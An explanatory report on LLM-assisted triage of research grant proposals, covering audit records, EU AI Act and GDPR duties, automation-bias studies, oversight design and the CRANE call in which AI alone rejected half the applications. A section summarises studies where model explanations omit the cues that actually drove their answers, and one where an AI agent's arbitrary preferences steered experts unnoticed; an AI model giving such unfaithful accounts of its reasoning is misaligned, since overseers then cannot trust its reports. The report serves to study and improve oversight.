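The extracted text belongs in the first field because converting a PDF can introduce errors. Three of the four sets of UKRI proposals arrived as PDFs, which Thelwall and colleagues converted to plain text with a program called GROBID. Such software can scramble a table or lose a column. A checker who opens the PDF sees a complete proposal and has no reason to suspect that the model received a damaged one.

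The record should contain the actual value of each setting rather than "default", since defaults vary between models and change with software updates. It should also contain the length of the text that the model processed, because some programs that run open-weight models have a default limit on how much text the model reads and drop the excess without warning.

Ordinary software logs cover the first half of the table much better than the second. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and model versions are not enough where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible or from poor oversight. For instance, two checkers may have agreed with an AI score partly because the screen showed it in red above the proposal.

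The funder should store the same record for proposals that pass, because otherwise an auditor can't check whether a similar proposal was treated differently. The system should write each entry when the step happens and add corrections as new entries, so that nobody can alter earlier entries after a complaint. A checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, helps detect alterations because any later change to the file produces a different code.

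### Why a model's reasons don't explain its score

The table includes the checkers' reasons because a model's own justification is another raw output. An LLM writes its answer one piece at a time, so reasons written after the score can't have caused it. Reasons written before the score can affect it, but so can features of the proposal that the model never mentions.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that a model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples in which the correct answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it. The team read 426 explanations for these biased answers, and only one mentioned the pattern.

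Later models that write out long reasoning before they answer did better, but not well enough for an audit. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions and examined cases where the hint had changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The strongest models of late 2026 may disclose such influences more often, but a funder would have to test the one it uses. In a grant competition, a famous university's name might influence a proposal's score while the model's justification discusses only the methods.

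Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) also compares Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 with the computation inside the model. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. The model's explanation, however, was the school method of carrying the one, which it had probably picked up from human writing.

Accurate comments can mislead in the same way. In the PaperAnchor experiment, most reviews quoted a planted contradiction that hardly affected the score. An applicant who read such a review would assume the proposal had failed because of the contradiction.

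To find out whether a stated reason affected the score, staff can change the relevant feature and score the proposal again. If the model cited a sample of only 40 people as a weakness, they can make a copy with an adequate sample and see whether the score rises. They need many runs of each version because scores vary even when the proposal stays the same. Given the variation that Thorne and colleagues measured for single-pass reviews by GPT-OSS-20B, distinguishing a change of 0.3 points from chance would take about 70 runs per version. The "la Caixa" Foundation's practice of removing one section at a time applies the same principle and gives better evidence of cause than any written explanation.

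A model's comments can still direct a checker to a possible flaw. The checker then has to confirm that the flaw is real and justifies rejection, and record that judgement as their own.

### Retention, privacy and withdrawn models

A funder should keep the record at least until the deadline for challenging the decision has passed and any challenge is over. Where a rejection affects the next round, as at the "la Caixa" Foundation, the funder should keep the record through that round too. Data for checking bias need to be kept longer, because a funder may have to combine several years of proposals before it can compare groups.

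Data-protection law limits how long organisations may hold personal data, so the funder cannot keep everything forever. Proposals contain names, career histories and sometimes explanations of illness or parental leave. The funder can store identities separately from scores, restrict who can link them, and delete the full text earlier than the scores. After the text is deleted, though, an auditor can still check the arithmetic but can no longer assess whether a proposal deserved its score.

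Testing for unfair treatment may require even more sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity or disability. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union), an amendment passed in July 2026, widens the legal basis for using such data to detect and correct bias. Organisations that use AI systems, including systems outside the high-risk category, can now also rely on it, but only exceptionally, where strictly necessary and with safeguards.

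Vendors can withdraw commercial models while the records of their use still exist. OpenAI gave developers access to GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and ended that access in July, less than five months later. UKRI's median time to process an applicant-led bid is longer, at 195 days. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but that doesn't give customers access to them. A funder could ask for a contract that guarantees access until the complaints period ends.

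Even when the model is still available, a rerun may not reproduce the original answer. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, sent the same prompt to a Qwen model 1,000 times with the temperature set to zero, which should remove deliberate randomness. It got 80 different answers because the calculations varied slightly with how many requests the server was handling at once. The stored outputs are therefore the evidence of what the tool originally produced, and a rerun is useful mainly for showing how much the score varies.

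### The law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act sets its most demanding documentation rules for "high-risk" systems. A stand-alone tool is high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act, unless an exemption applies. Research grants aren't on the list. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the list is exhaustive, so a funder has to check whether its tool falls under one of three related entries.

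The entry on public benefits covers essential support that applicants typically depend on, such as sickness benefit and social housing. An ordinary research grant isn't support of that kind. The entry on education comes closer to covering some schemes, because the draft's examples include a system that uses income and family size to decide whether someone is eligible for a scholarship. A tool that selects doctoral students for funded places could well be high-risk.

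The hardest case is the entry on employment, which covers selecting people for work, including self-employed people. The Commission says in a footnote that a tool for judging tenders or responses to requests for proposals isn't high-risk merely because a self-employed person might submit one. But the tool must not in effect evaluate or select the person instead of the proposal. If the same reasoning applies to grants, a tool that assesses only the scientific plan is probably outside the category. A tool that scores career records for a personal fellowship, which may pay the winner's salary, could be inside it. Many project grants fall between these cases because reviewers also judge whether the team can do the work.

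Leaving the final decision to a person doesn't take a tool out of the category. The Act exempts some listed uses that pose little risk, such as organising files, but never a system that profiles people. The European Commission published draft guidelines for consultation on 19 May 2026 and has not yet issued a final version. The draft also exempts tools that look for patterns in past admissions decisions without influencing them. UKRI's retrospective trial is similar in design, although UKRI is outside the EU and the Act would normally apply to it only if someone used the tool's output in the EU.

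The provider of a high-risk tool must prepare technical documentation, including datasheets on the origin, selection and labelling of the training data, and keep it for ten years. The provider is the organisation that develops the tool or has it developed under its own name, so a funder that builds its own tool is the provider. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, the system must also be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime.

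Providers must keep those logs for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, and so must organisations that use the system, according to datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act*. Six months would be too short for a funder that takes as long to decide as UKRI. If UKRI scored each proposal on arrival and deleted the log six months later, more than half of applicants would still be waiting for a decision. The Act requires a period appropriate to the system's purpose, so a funder shouldn't assume that six months is enough.

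These duties don't apply yet. The July 2026 amendment postponed the rules for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, largely because technical standards and national supervision were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard, on quality management. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 for systems in use before the rules apply, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*.

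The rules for developers of general-purpose models already apply, whatever the customer uses the model for. Besides publishing the training summary, most developers must give technical information to organisations that build the model into their own systems. A funder in the EU that builds a model into its scoring tool can ask what type of data the model was trained on and where the data came from.

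In Britain, the closest counterpart is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which is a government policy rather than a statute. Central government departments, and public bodies that deal directly with the public, must publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting people. The record covers the tool's purpose, data, risks and role in the decision, and who is responsible for it. It describes the tool as a whole, so it can't show why a particular proposal failed. UKRI's retrospective trial probably doesn't need such a record, since it won't influence any award. If UKRI later used AI to reject live proposals, the case for publishing one would be strong.

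## Human review and the power to override

An audit trail can prove that a person approved a rejection, but not that the person would have noticed a mistake. The "la Caixa" Foundation, ARPA-H and Stanford Impact Labs all leave final decisions to people. How well this protects applicants depends on what those people see, how long they have, and whether they disagree with the tool when it is wrong.

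### What counts as a real check

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents. Seven asked for "meaningful" human oversight, but none defined it precisely. A funder can be more specific. Human review of an AI recommendation is a real check if the reviewer:

- can read the whole proposal, and not only the tool's score or summary
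- has enough time to do so
- knows the field well enough to recognise a good idea that looks odd
- can reverse the recommendation without asking permission or doing extra work
- forms a judgement before seeing the AI score, or apart from it

Funders use "human review" to mean different tasks. Staff who approve every output see hundreds of scores and have little reason to open any particular proposal. Checkers at the "la Caixa" Foundation read only the flagged proposals, so they focus on the mistakes that hurt applicants most. At Stanford Impact Labs, people review every proposal and treat the AI system's report as an extra opinion.

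The foundation's checkers know that the models have flagged the proposals they check. At a workshop after the 2022 trial, they worried that knowing this would stop them from reading neutrally, and discussed whether the foundation should withhold it. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues reply that checkers who didn't know about the flag couldn't look for a reasonable doubt about it, and would have to do a full review. They also want checkers to remember that reinstating a weak proposal is the less serious mistake, but checkers may still give the flag too much weight.

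### How AI advice changes decisions

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough independent checking. Anchoring is a related effect in which people move their own estimate towards a number they have seen.

The experiment closest to grant triage used entries to a competition run by MIT Solve, which supports social-impact projects. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 evaluators make 3,002 decisions about 48 entries. Some worked alone, some saw a language model's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with written reasons. Evaluators with AI help were 19% more likely than those working alone to agree with the AI's recommendations, especially when it recommended rejection. Both groups with AI help made better decisions than those working alone,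 but the written reasons brought no further improvement.

A later version of the research is less favourable to written reasons. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that recommendations alone improved decisions, while recommendations with reasons did not. Evaluators who read the reasons were more likely to follow bad advice to reject entries that an independent expert panel would have advanced. Both versions describe 228 evaluators at MIT Solve, so the difference probably comes from the analysis rather than new data. The evidence that explanations don't help is therefore stronger than the evidence that they cancel the benefit of the advice.

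A funder can cheaply hide the model's reasons until the checker has recorded a verdict. *Innovating with Generative AI* (De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues, 2026) recommends withholding them during screening. It also suggests having the AI write the strongest case for an idea before people score it, which could help checkers who otherwise see only a flag for rejection.

Experts can also be influenced when no option is clearly wrong. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 50 specialists in causal inference analysed data with an AI agent. According to Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026), they used Anthropic's Claude Code to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. One choice was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent. For each choice, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour,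 without the participants' knowledge.

Participants followed the agent's preference on 86% of the analytical choices, compared with 50% expected by chance. More than half later rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent. Following the agent wasn't a mistake, since both options were defensible. But many proposals near a funding line are also about equally defensible, so a tool's arbitrary preferences could decide which ones get funded. A checker's written reasons, however sincere, are also weak evidence of independent judgement.

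Overall accuracy can hide an AI tool's influence on reviewers. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) compared two designs with 290 people, one that gave recommendations and one built around weighing hypotheses. Performance was identical, but people who got recommendations accepted less evidence as sufficient, which changed the kinds of mistakes they made. Experts were as susceptible as novices. In a funder's triage, the same change could lead reviewers to pass fewer weak proposals and reject more good ones, without changing the total number of errors.

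### How large the effect is

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, both alone and with AI help. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could count cases of automation bias. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts adopted an AI recommendation that contradicted their own assessment. The switch improved the answer in 29 cases and replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one in 38, or 7% of all assisted estimates. Time pressure didn't make these harmful switches more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

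The 7% understates the risk when the AI is wrong, because many of the 560 estimates were made when the AI was right. A funder should also report harmful switches as a share of cases where the reviewer was right and the tool was wrong.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), also about pathology, measures anchoring by how far people move towards the AI's answer:

shift = |revised − own| / (|revised − AI| + |revised − own|).

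A reviewer who first gives a proposal 5, sees an AI score of 3 and changes to 4 has a shift of 0.5, because they moved half of the way to the AI's score. A reviewer who keeps their first score has a shift of 0, and one who adopts the AI's score has a shift of 1.

A shift above 0 isn't necessarily a bias. If the AI score were as informative as the reviewer's and its errors were independent, the best response would be to move halfway toward it, a shift of 0.5. Gemma 3 27B agreed with UK reviewers less than they agreed with one another, but the ideal shift would still be about 0.4 if its errors were independent and the funder rescaled its scores.

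If the funder then averages the revised score with the AI's, the AI has too much influence. In the example, the average of 4 and 3 is 3.5, which gives the AI three quarters of the influence and the reviewer one quarter. If the funder wants two opinions, it should average the reviewer's original 5 with the AI's 3.

Automation bias also seems weaker among experts doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. All four that didn't find it tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, while five of the nine that did used online workers with little stake in the answer. Grant reviewers are experts, but a checker paid to process a long list of flags may have incentives closer to an online worker's.

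The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated material with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. A funder that asks checkers for a written explanation only when they reinstate a proposal makes rejection the easier choice, so it should ask for reasons for both decisions.

### People also reject good advice

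People can also trust a tool too little. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research on "algorithm aversion", the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it outperforms human judgement. Green reports that American judges frequently override algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial, which leads to more detention. Some judges were also harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score.

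A reviewer might dismiss a correct warning about a small sample because the tool had misread the previous proposal. Encouraging reviewers to override the tool more often is therefore not a remedy in itself, because the funder needs them to override the recommendations that are wrong.

### Why deferring to a tool can be wrong

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the "weak" form, which they regard as negligence, a person doesn't look at evidence that contradicts the machine. In the "strong" form, the person sees that evidence and follows the machine anyway.

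Jovchevski and colleagues object to strong automation bias because a checker owes the applicant reasons about the proposal, such as a flaw in the method. A checker who finds no flaw but rejects the proposal because the tool is usually right has only given a reason about the tool. The human signature then suggests that someone judged the proposal when nobody did. They consider an error made this way more troubling than the same error by a system that openly had authority to decide.

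An uncertain person may be rational to trust a system with a good record, but that record isn't enough when the person has a specific reason to distrust the system in the case at hand. For example, a loan officer might think an applicant with irregular income is creditworthy and know that the system's data underrepresent such workers, yet still accept its high-risk label. A checker who defers to a tool on a highly unusual proposal makes the same mistake.

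Their argument is strongest for life-and-death decisions, such as those in medicine and war, and they accept that deference can be reasonable when a system is clearly better than people. Research grants have lower stakes, but a funder that tells applicants an expert will judge each rejection has committed to providing that judgement, however accurate the tool is.

Two proposed types of design are meant to make people think again. "Reflection machines" prompt users to reconsider their reasoning, and "defeaters" warn them when an output may be unreliable. For grants, a defeater could be a notice that a proposal differs greatly from those the tool was trained on.

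### Whether oversight rules make bad tools acceptable

Green thinks the usual rules requiring human oversight do more harm than good. He argues that people are bad at telling which outputs are wrong, and that explanations and training don't fix this. The rules then give officials false confidence in tools they might otherwise refuse to buy. They also shift blame onto the people using the tools. After a faulty facial-recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed the investigators, even though he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

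Green also finds a contradiction in a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling on a tool that predicts reoffending. The court allowed judges to consider its scores, but upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without them. If a score can't change any decision, there is no point in using it, and if it can, officials must be relying on it to some extent. Funders face the same difficulty when they say a triage tool saves work but doesn't decide anything.

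In proposal triage at the "la Caixa" Foundation, though, a bad override does less harm than in court. Checkers can only reinstate proposals, so a mistake leads to a few unnecessary peer reviews, whereas a judge's mistake can put someone in jail. There is also some evidence of useful overrides. Green cites a study of a child-welfare tool in Pennsylvania whose users corrected many of its errors, and evaluators at MIT Solve made better decisions with AI recommendations than without them.

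These replies show that oversight can work, but they don't show that a particular funder's oversight does. Green would require an agency to justify its tool in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight is effective, and to win public approval before using it. It is reasonable to expect that evidence from any funder, though requiring public approval may be excessive for a small charity.

### Why an override rate is ambiguous

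The "la Caixa" Foundation's checkers reversed 38% of flags in 2025. That could mean careful checkers were correcting a poor tool, or that careless ones were reversing flags almost at random. These invented examples each have 100 flagged proposals:

| | Good proposals flagged | Good ones reinstated | Weak ones reinstated | Override rate | Good ones still rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor tool, careful checkers | 40 | 36 | 2 | 38% | 4 |
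| Better tool, random checkers | 10 | 4 | 34 | 38% | 6 |
| Perfect tool, careful checkers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Better tool, inattentive checkers | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 10 |

A low override rate becomes harder to interpret as tools improve. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that more reliable AI can make careful oversight harder and more expensive to motivate. If only one flag in 200 is wrong, a checker who reads 50 proposals will probably find no mistakes. Their override rate will then be the same as if they had approved everything without checking, so neither the rate nor their own experience gives them a reason to stay attentive.

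### Planted mistakes and blind second reviews

To tell whether checkers agree with a tool because it is good or because they are inattentive, a funder can give them some recommendations that it knows to be wrong. It mixes strong past proposals into the list of flagged ones and counts how many the checkers reinstate. Checkers should know that such tests happen, but not which proposals are tests. Any current proposal used as a test must go to peer review, whatever the checkers decide.

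The funder needs to compare this figure with the reinstatement rate for proposals that really are weak. Checkers who reinstate 38% of both kinds are no better than chance. Signal detection theory, which Benk and Miller used, combines the two rates in one number:

*d′* = *z*(share of good proposals reinstated) − *z*(share of weak proposals reinstated).

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. If checkers reinstate 80% of the good proposals and 30% of the weak ones, *d′* is 0.84 + 0.52, or about 1.4. If they reinstate every proposal or choose at random, they show no ability to tell the two kinds apart. If checkers reinstate 45 of 50 planted proposals, the true reinstatement rate is probably between 78% and 97%.

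*Think Before You Accept* (2026) uses a similar design to study how students respond to AI advice on their own research proposals. Each student got four sound and four flawed suggestions. One group of 65 had to accept or reject each suggestion, and another group of 65 also had to explain every decision. The mix matters because if all eight suggestions were flawed, a student who rejected everything would look vigilant.

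A funder can plant mistakes to test whether checkers notice errors, and use blind second reviews to test whether flags change their judgement. In a blind review, other experts receive a mix of flagged and unflagged proposals, without seeing the flags, and decide whether each deserves peer review. Suppose they would reject 40% of the flagged proposals, while the checkers who knew about the flags rejected 62% of the same ones. If both groups had similar expertise, time and instructions, the flags probably made the checkers harsher. Full peer review of the disputed proposals would show which group was right more often.

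Carbonell Cortés and colleagues are right that blind reading takes longer, but the funder needs it only for a sample.

### When to show the AI score

The order in which reviewers form an opinion and see the score affects both their independence and the amount of work the tool saves.

| When people see the AI score | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| After they have recorded their own score | The funder keeps an independent human opinion and can measure any shift | It saves no reviewing time |
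| Before they read the proposal | They can work faster and concentrate on suspected flaws | Nobody knows what they would have thought without it |
| Just before the panel settles its shortlist | Most human judgements are already complete | The score may decide the close cases, where evidence is weakest |

Asking reviewers for their own judgement before they see the AI's helps but doesn't guarantee that their final decision is independent. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants who were paid for each correct decision judged each candidate alone, then saw an AI recommendation with no reasoning, brief reasoning or extensive reasoning, and decided again. As the title indicates, the reasoning increased trust but led people to use less of the knowledge that only they had. The funder should therefore keep each reviewer's first score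 and limit what reviewers see before they revise it.

AI can also comment on a reviewer's work instead of scoring the proposal. At ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, some reviewers received AI feedback after they wrote their reviews. *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) studies how they experienced it. A funder could use such feedback to catch vague or unsupported criticism without showing reviewers an AI score, although the feedback might still influence the scores they give.

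Stanford Impact Labs tried the late reveal in its 2025–26 round. It receives more than 70 letters of interest a year and usually shortlists about 15. Stanford Impact Labs says the AI reports influenced some marginal decisions, raised points that reviewers had missed, and later helped staff find subject experts and prepare interview questions. The AI system took two days and cost about $200, compared with $3,000 for the normal first-round review.

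The test shows that the reports were useful to staff, but not that they improved the shortlist. It had no randomly selected comparison group of proposals without AI reports. The comparison with $3,000 also doesn't apply if people still review every proposal. In the next round, the funder could lock in a provisional shortlist, reveal reports for a random half of the marginal proposals, and have outside experts judge all the marginal proposals blind.

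### A randomised trial of panels

Even if AI advice makes individual reviewers more accurate, the panel may not choose better proposals. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Zewe (2026) reports in *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* that researchers at MIT have modelled when an AI assistant will raise or lower a team's accuracy. A funder still has to find out which effect an assistant has on its own panels.

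*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) gives a framework for this. Researchers randomly decide which cases come with AI recommendations, then compare people alone, people with AI and AI alone. For grants, whole panels are a better unit than single proposals, because members who see AI scores for some proposals may change how they judge the others. A trial could work like this:

1. Divide the proposals into similar sets and send each set to two panels.
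2. Draw lots to decide which panel sees the AI scores.
3. Record both panels' decisions and the ranking the tool would have produced alone.
4. Have about ten new reviewers judge every proposal without seeing the AI scores or the panels' decisions.
5. Compare all three sets of choices with the new reviewers' average, and count false rejections separately.

The average score from ten reviewers would have a reliability of about 0.76 if they agreed as much as reviewers did in the UK competitions. Using ten reviewers is expensive, but it provides a standard for funded and unfunded proposals alike.

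The trial also has to be large. If panels alone make the right decision 70% of the time, detecting an improvement to 80% would take about 290 decisions in each group, and detecting an improvement to 75% would take about 1,250. Using the same proposals in both groups reduces the number needed, but it increases because decisions made by the same panel are correlated.

Reviewers on the panels without AI must not use it privately. According to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), one study estimated that at least 15.8% of reviews for ICLR 2024 were AI-assisted. Papers that received such a review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted, and for borderline papers the difference was 4.9 points, though the researchers had to infer which reviews involved AI. If grant reviewers also used AI privately, the comparison between panels would be less reliable.

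The trial should also run for more than one round, because members may trust a tool more as they get used to it, or less after it makes a mistake. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) covers how to design these longer trials.

### The law on automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation can make them only with the person's explicit consent, under a law that authorises them, or where a contract requires them. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues say the foundation's human checks keep its system compliant with Article 22.

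Human involvement has to be more than a formality. Britain's data-protection regulator says, in guidance quoted by Green, that a decision doesn't escape Article 22 "just because a human has 'rubber-stamped' it". Green adds that regulators treat constant agreement with an algorithm as a warning sign. A funder whose checkers rarely disagree with a good tool would therefore need results from planted tests to show that the checkers are paying attention.

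The EU Court of Justice extended Article 22 in December 2023, in a case about the German credit-rating company SCHUFA (C-634/21). SCHUFA calculated a score, and a bank then decided whether to lend. A low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The ruling would matter most to a funder that buys scores from an outside company and nearly always follows them. It is harder to apply to checkers who reverse more than a third of flags after reading the proposals.

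Article 22 may not cover every grant applicant, because being refused a grant doesn't always affect a person significantly enough. Being refused a fellowship that would pay the applicant's salary probably does. This is less certain for a project grant, especially where a university is the formal applicant and the researcher has other funding.

In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with more permissive rules. A decision is solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved, and in judging this, funders must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, such as scoring a person's career record. Funders can make significant automated decisions more freely than in the EU, but they must tell applicants and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, which could include a mention of illness to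 explain a career break.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and disregard or reverse its output. Like the Act's documentation rules for such systems, this duty starts in December 2027 and may cover some fellowships but probably not most project grants. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues already use Article 14 as a guide for their checkers' right to override.

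## Telling applicants, hearing appeals and correcting errors

A human check protects only the applicants whose proposals reach a human. In 2026 a British network for cybersecurity research used AI alone to reject half of the applications to one of its calls. It had told applicants that it might use AI, but not that it might reject their proposals before anyone had read them. After academics protested, it agreed to review every application again.

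### The CRANE call

Oxford University's computer science department leads CRANE, a cybersecurity research network with £6 million from the EPSRC, according to ITPro's *New research network launched to bolster UK's cybersecurity*. CRANE opened a call for pilot projects on 15 June 2026 with about £580,000 to award. Each project could receive up to £50,000, so there was enough for 11 projects at the maximum. Applications closed on 31 July, and CRANE planned to announce the results by 11 September, six weeks later.

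CRANE (2026) told applicants on page 8 of its nine-page call document that it "may use AI tools in initial assessment of proposals". It added that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and that the award panel would decide the final ranking. CRANE's web page for the call, *Securing Trust, Autonomy, and Resilience in Future Cyber Ecosystems*, gave the sums and deadlines but didn't mention AI in the assessment. On 25 September, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that AI had removed half the applications before anyone saw them.

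Read very literally, the call document allowed this, since an "initial assessment" can end in rejection and a panel can rank whatever is left. But CRANE also wrote that reviewers and panel members would assess applications against seven criteria and that the panel would identify unfundable ones, so applicants had good reason to expect that a person would read their work. The call's topics included how to keep meaningful human control when people work with AI.

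CRANE promised to share proposals only with its management team and peer reviewers, and said any use of AI would respect confidentiality. It didn't name a tool or say whether the tool would run on another company's computers. Research Professional later reported that the funder had defended its data security, according to the University of Sheffield's press list.

The timing was awkward for UKRI, which had promised earlier in September, in *Improving the funding service*, "appropriate controls and safeguards" for its own work on AI-assisted assessment. Salmon also quotes UKRI's commitment to "maintaining the centrality of human judgement to funding decisions". CRANE distributes UKRI money through its own reviewers and panel, so researchers lost a chance at that money because of an AI tool before UKRI had tested one. UKRI could prevent a repeat by making its rules on AI a condition of every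 grant that a network redistributes.

CRANE had little published research to rely on. Thelwall and colleagues wrote in the same month that nobody had published a study of how accurately LLMs score contemporary grant applications. They suggest that LLM scores might help identify the weakest proposals for quick rejection, but rejecting half of a competition removes far more than the weakest few. At that cutoff, a tool no better than their best model would reject roughly 29% of the reviewers' top proposals. CRANE's tool may have been much better, but a funder needs evidence of that before using it to reject applicants.

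Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported on 5 October that CRANE had promised to reassess all the applications. CRANE's *Calls and Funding* lists the call as closed and gives no result for the new review. Even successful applicants may suffer from the delay, because CRANE had planned for projects to start between October and December and finish by June 2027.

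### Five things an applicant might get

People who ask for a "right of appeal" against AI may want quite different things:

| | What the applicant gets | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A warning before applying that a tool may score or reject the proposal | Correct a mistake |
| Explanation | The reasons for the result, and how the tool contributed | Change the result |
| Appeal on procedure | A check that the funder followed its own rules | Correct a poor judgement made by the rules |
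| Appeal on merit | A second look at the scientific judgement | Guarantee independence, if the second reader sees the original verdict |
| Fresh review | A new assessment by people who haven't seen the old one | Make up for lost time |

CRANE gave a vague notice and ended up offering a fresh review, the most expensive remedy in the table. A clear notice would have needed only one sentence, such as "Software will reject about half of the proposals, and nobody will read those." Researchers could then have decided whether to spend days writing up to 4,000 words. Some would have objected in June, when CRANE could still have changed its plans.

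Other funders' statements leave similar gaps. In Wellcome's *Funders joint statement*, a group of research funders say they don't use generative AI to make funding decisions but may use secure AI tools to process applications. An applicant can't tell whether an early rejection would count as a decision or as processing. The notice should say whether a tool can stop a proposal from reaching a reviewer, and whether a person reads it before that happens.

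### What a useful explanation contains

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the EU Court of Justice considered what is covered by the GDPR right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The case arose when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check.

The court held that the company responsible must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, in a form the person can understand. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. The explanation is meant to let people contest the decision, which they can't do without knowing its basis.

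The judgment applies directly only where a grant rejection counts as an automated decision with a significant effect on the applicant, and it concerns personal data. A career record is clearly personal data. The proposal itself probably is too, since the same court ruled in 2017, in the *Nowak* case, that a candidate's written exam answers are. But the court's reasoning is a sensible guide for any funder. A rejected applicant should learn:

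- whether a person read the whole proposal before the rejection
- which parts of the proposal, and what other information, the tool used
- the score, the cutoff and the criteria
- which changes to the proposal would have altered the result
- how likely the same proposal would be to pass on another run
- how to challenge the decision, and by when

To find out what would have changed a proposal's score, a funder can have the tool score altered copies of it, since the funder can't rely on the reasons the model gives. If adding a missing power calculation lifts the average score above the cutoff, the applicant learns that the omission kept the tool's score below it.

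The item about another run matters most for close decisions. Suppose a proposal needs an average score of 4.25 over ten runs to pass. If eight runs give it a 4 and two give it a 5, it averages 4.2 and fails. If each run has a 20% chance of giving a 5 and otherwise gives a 4, a new set of ten would pass the proposal about a third of the time. An applicant whose letter listed only weaknesses in the proposal's method would not learn how much the result depended on chance.

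Such details could teach applicants how to tailor proposals to the tool. A funder can reduce this risk by releasing explanations only after the round has closed and by changing the prompt, with a new validation, before the next one. A vendor's wish for secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold the details. The court ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must show the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. A funder that buys a tool should therefore make sure the contract lets the funder explain its decisions.

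### Why funders rarely hear appeals on merit

Funders generally refuse to reopen scientific judgements. UKRI states that its funding decisions are final. CRANE's call document offered no route of appeal and left final decisions to the network's discretion.

NIH allows appeals on four grounds: bias, a conflict of interest, a lack of suitable expertise among the reviewers, and factual errors that could have substantially changed the outcome. A difference of scientific opinion isn't grounds for appeal. If an appeal succeeds, NIH reviews the same application again rather than awarding a grant.

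Under the rules of Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, ERC applicants have 30 days to request a review if they think the ERC didn't apply its evaluation procedure correctly. They can't challenge its view of the proposal's merits. A committee of staff who took no part in the evaluation examines the complaint and can recommend a re-evaluation, carried out mainly by new experts.

Without these limits, many rejected applicants could win an appeal on merit by finding a more sympathetic reader, since the American experiment of 1981 suggests that a second panel would reverse about a quarter of decisions. People with the time and confidence to appeal would get a second chance that equally good applicants didn't, and the money for successful appeals would have to come from other applicants' grants.

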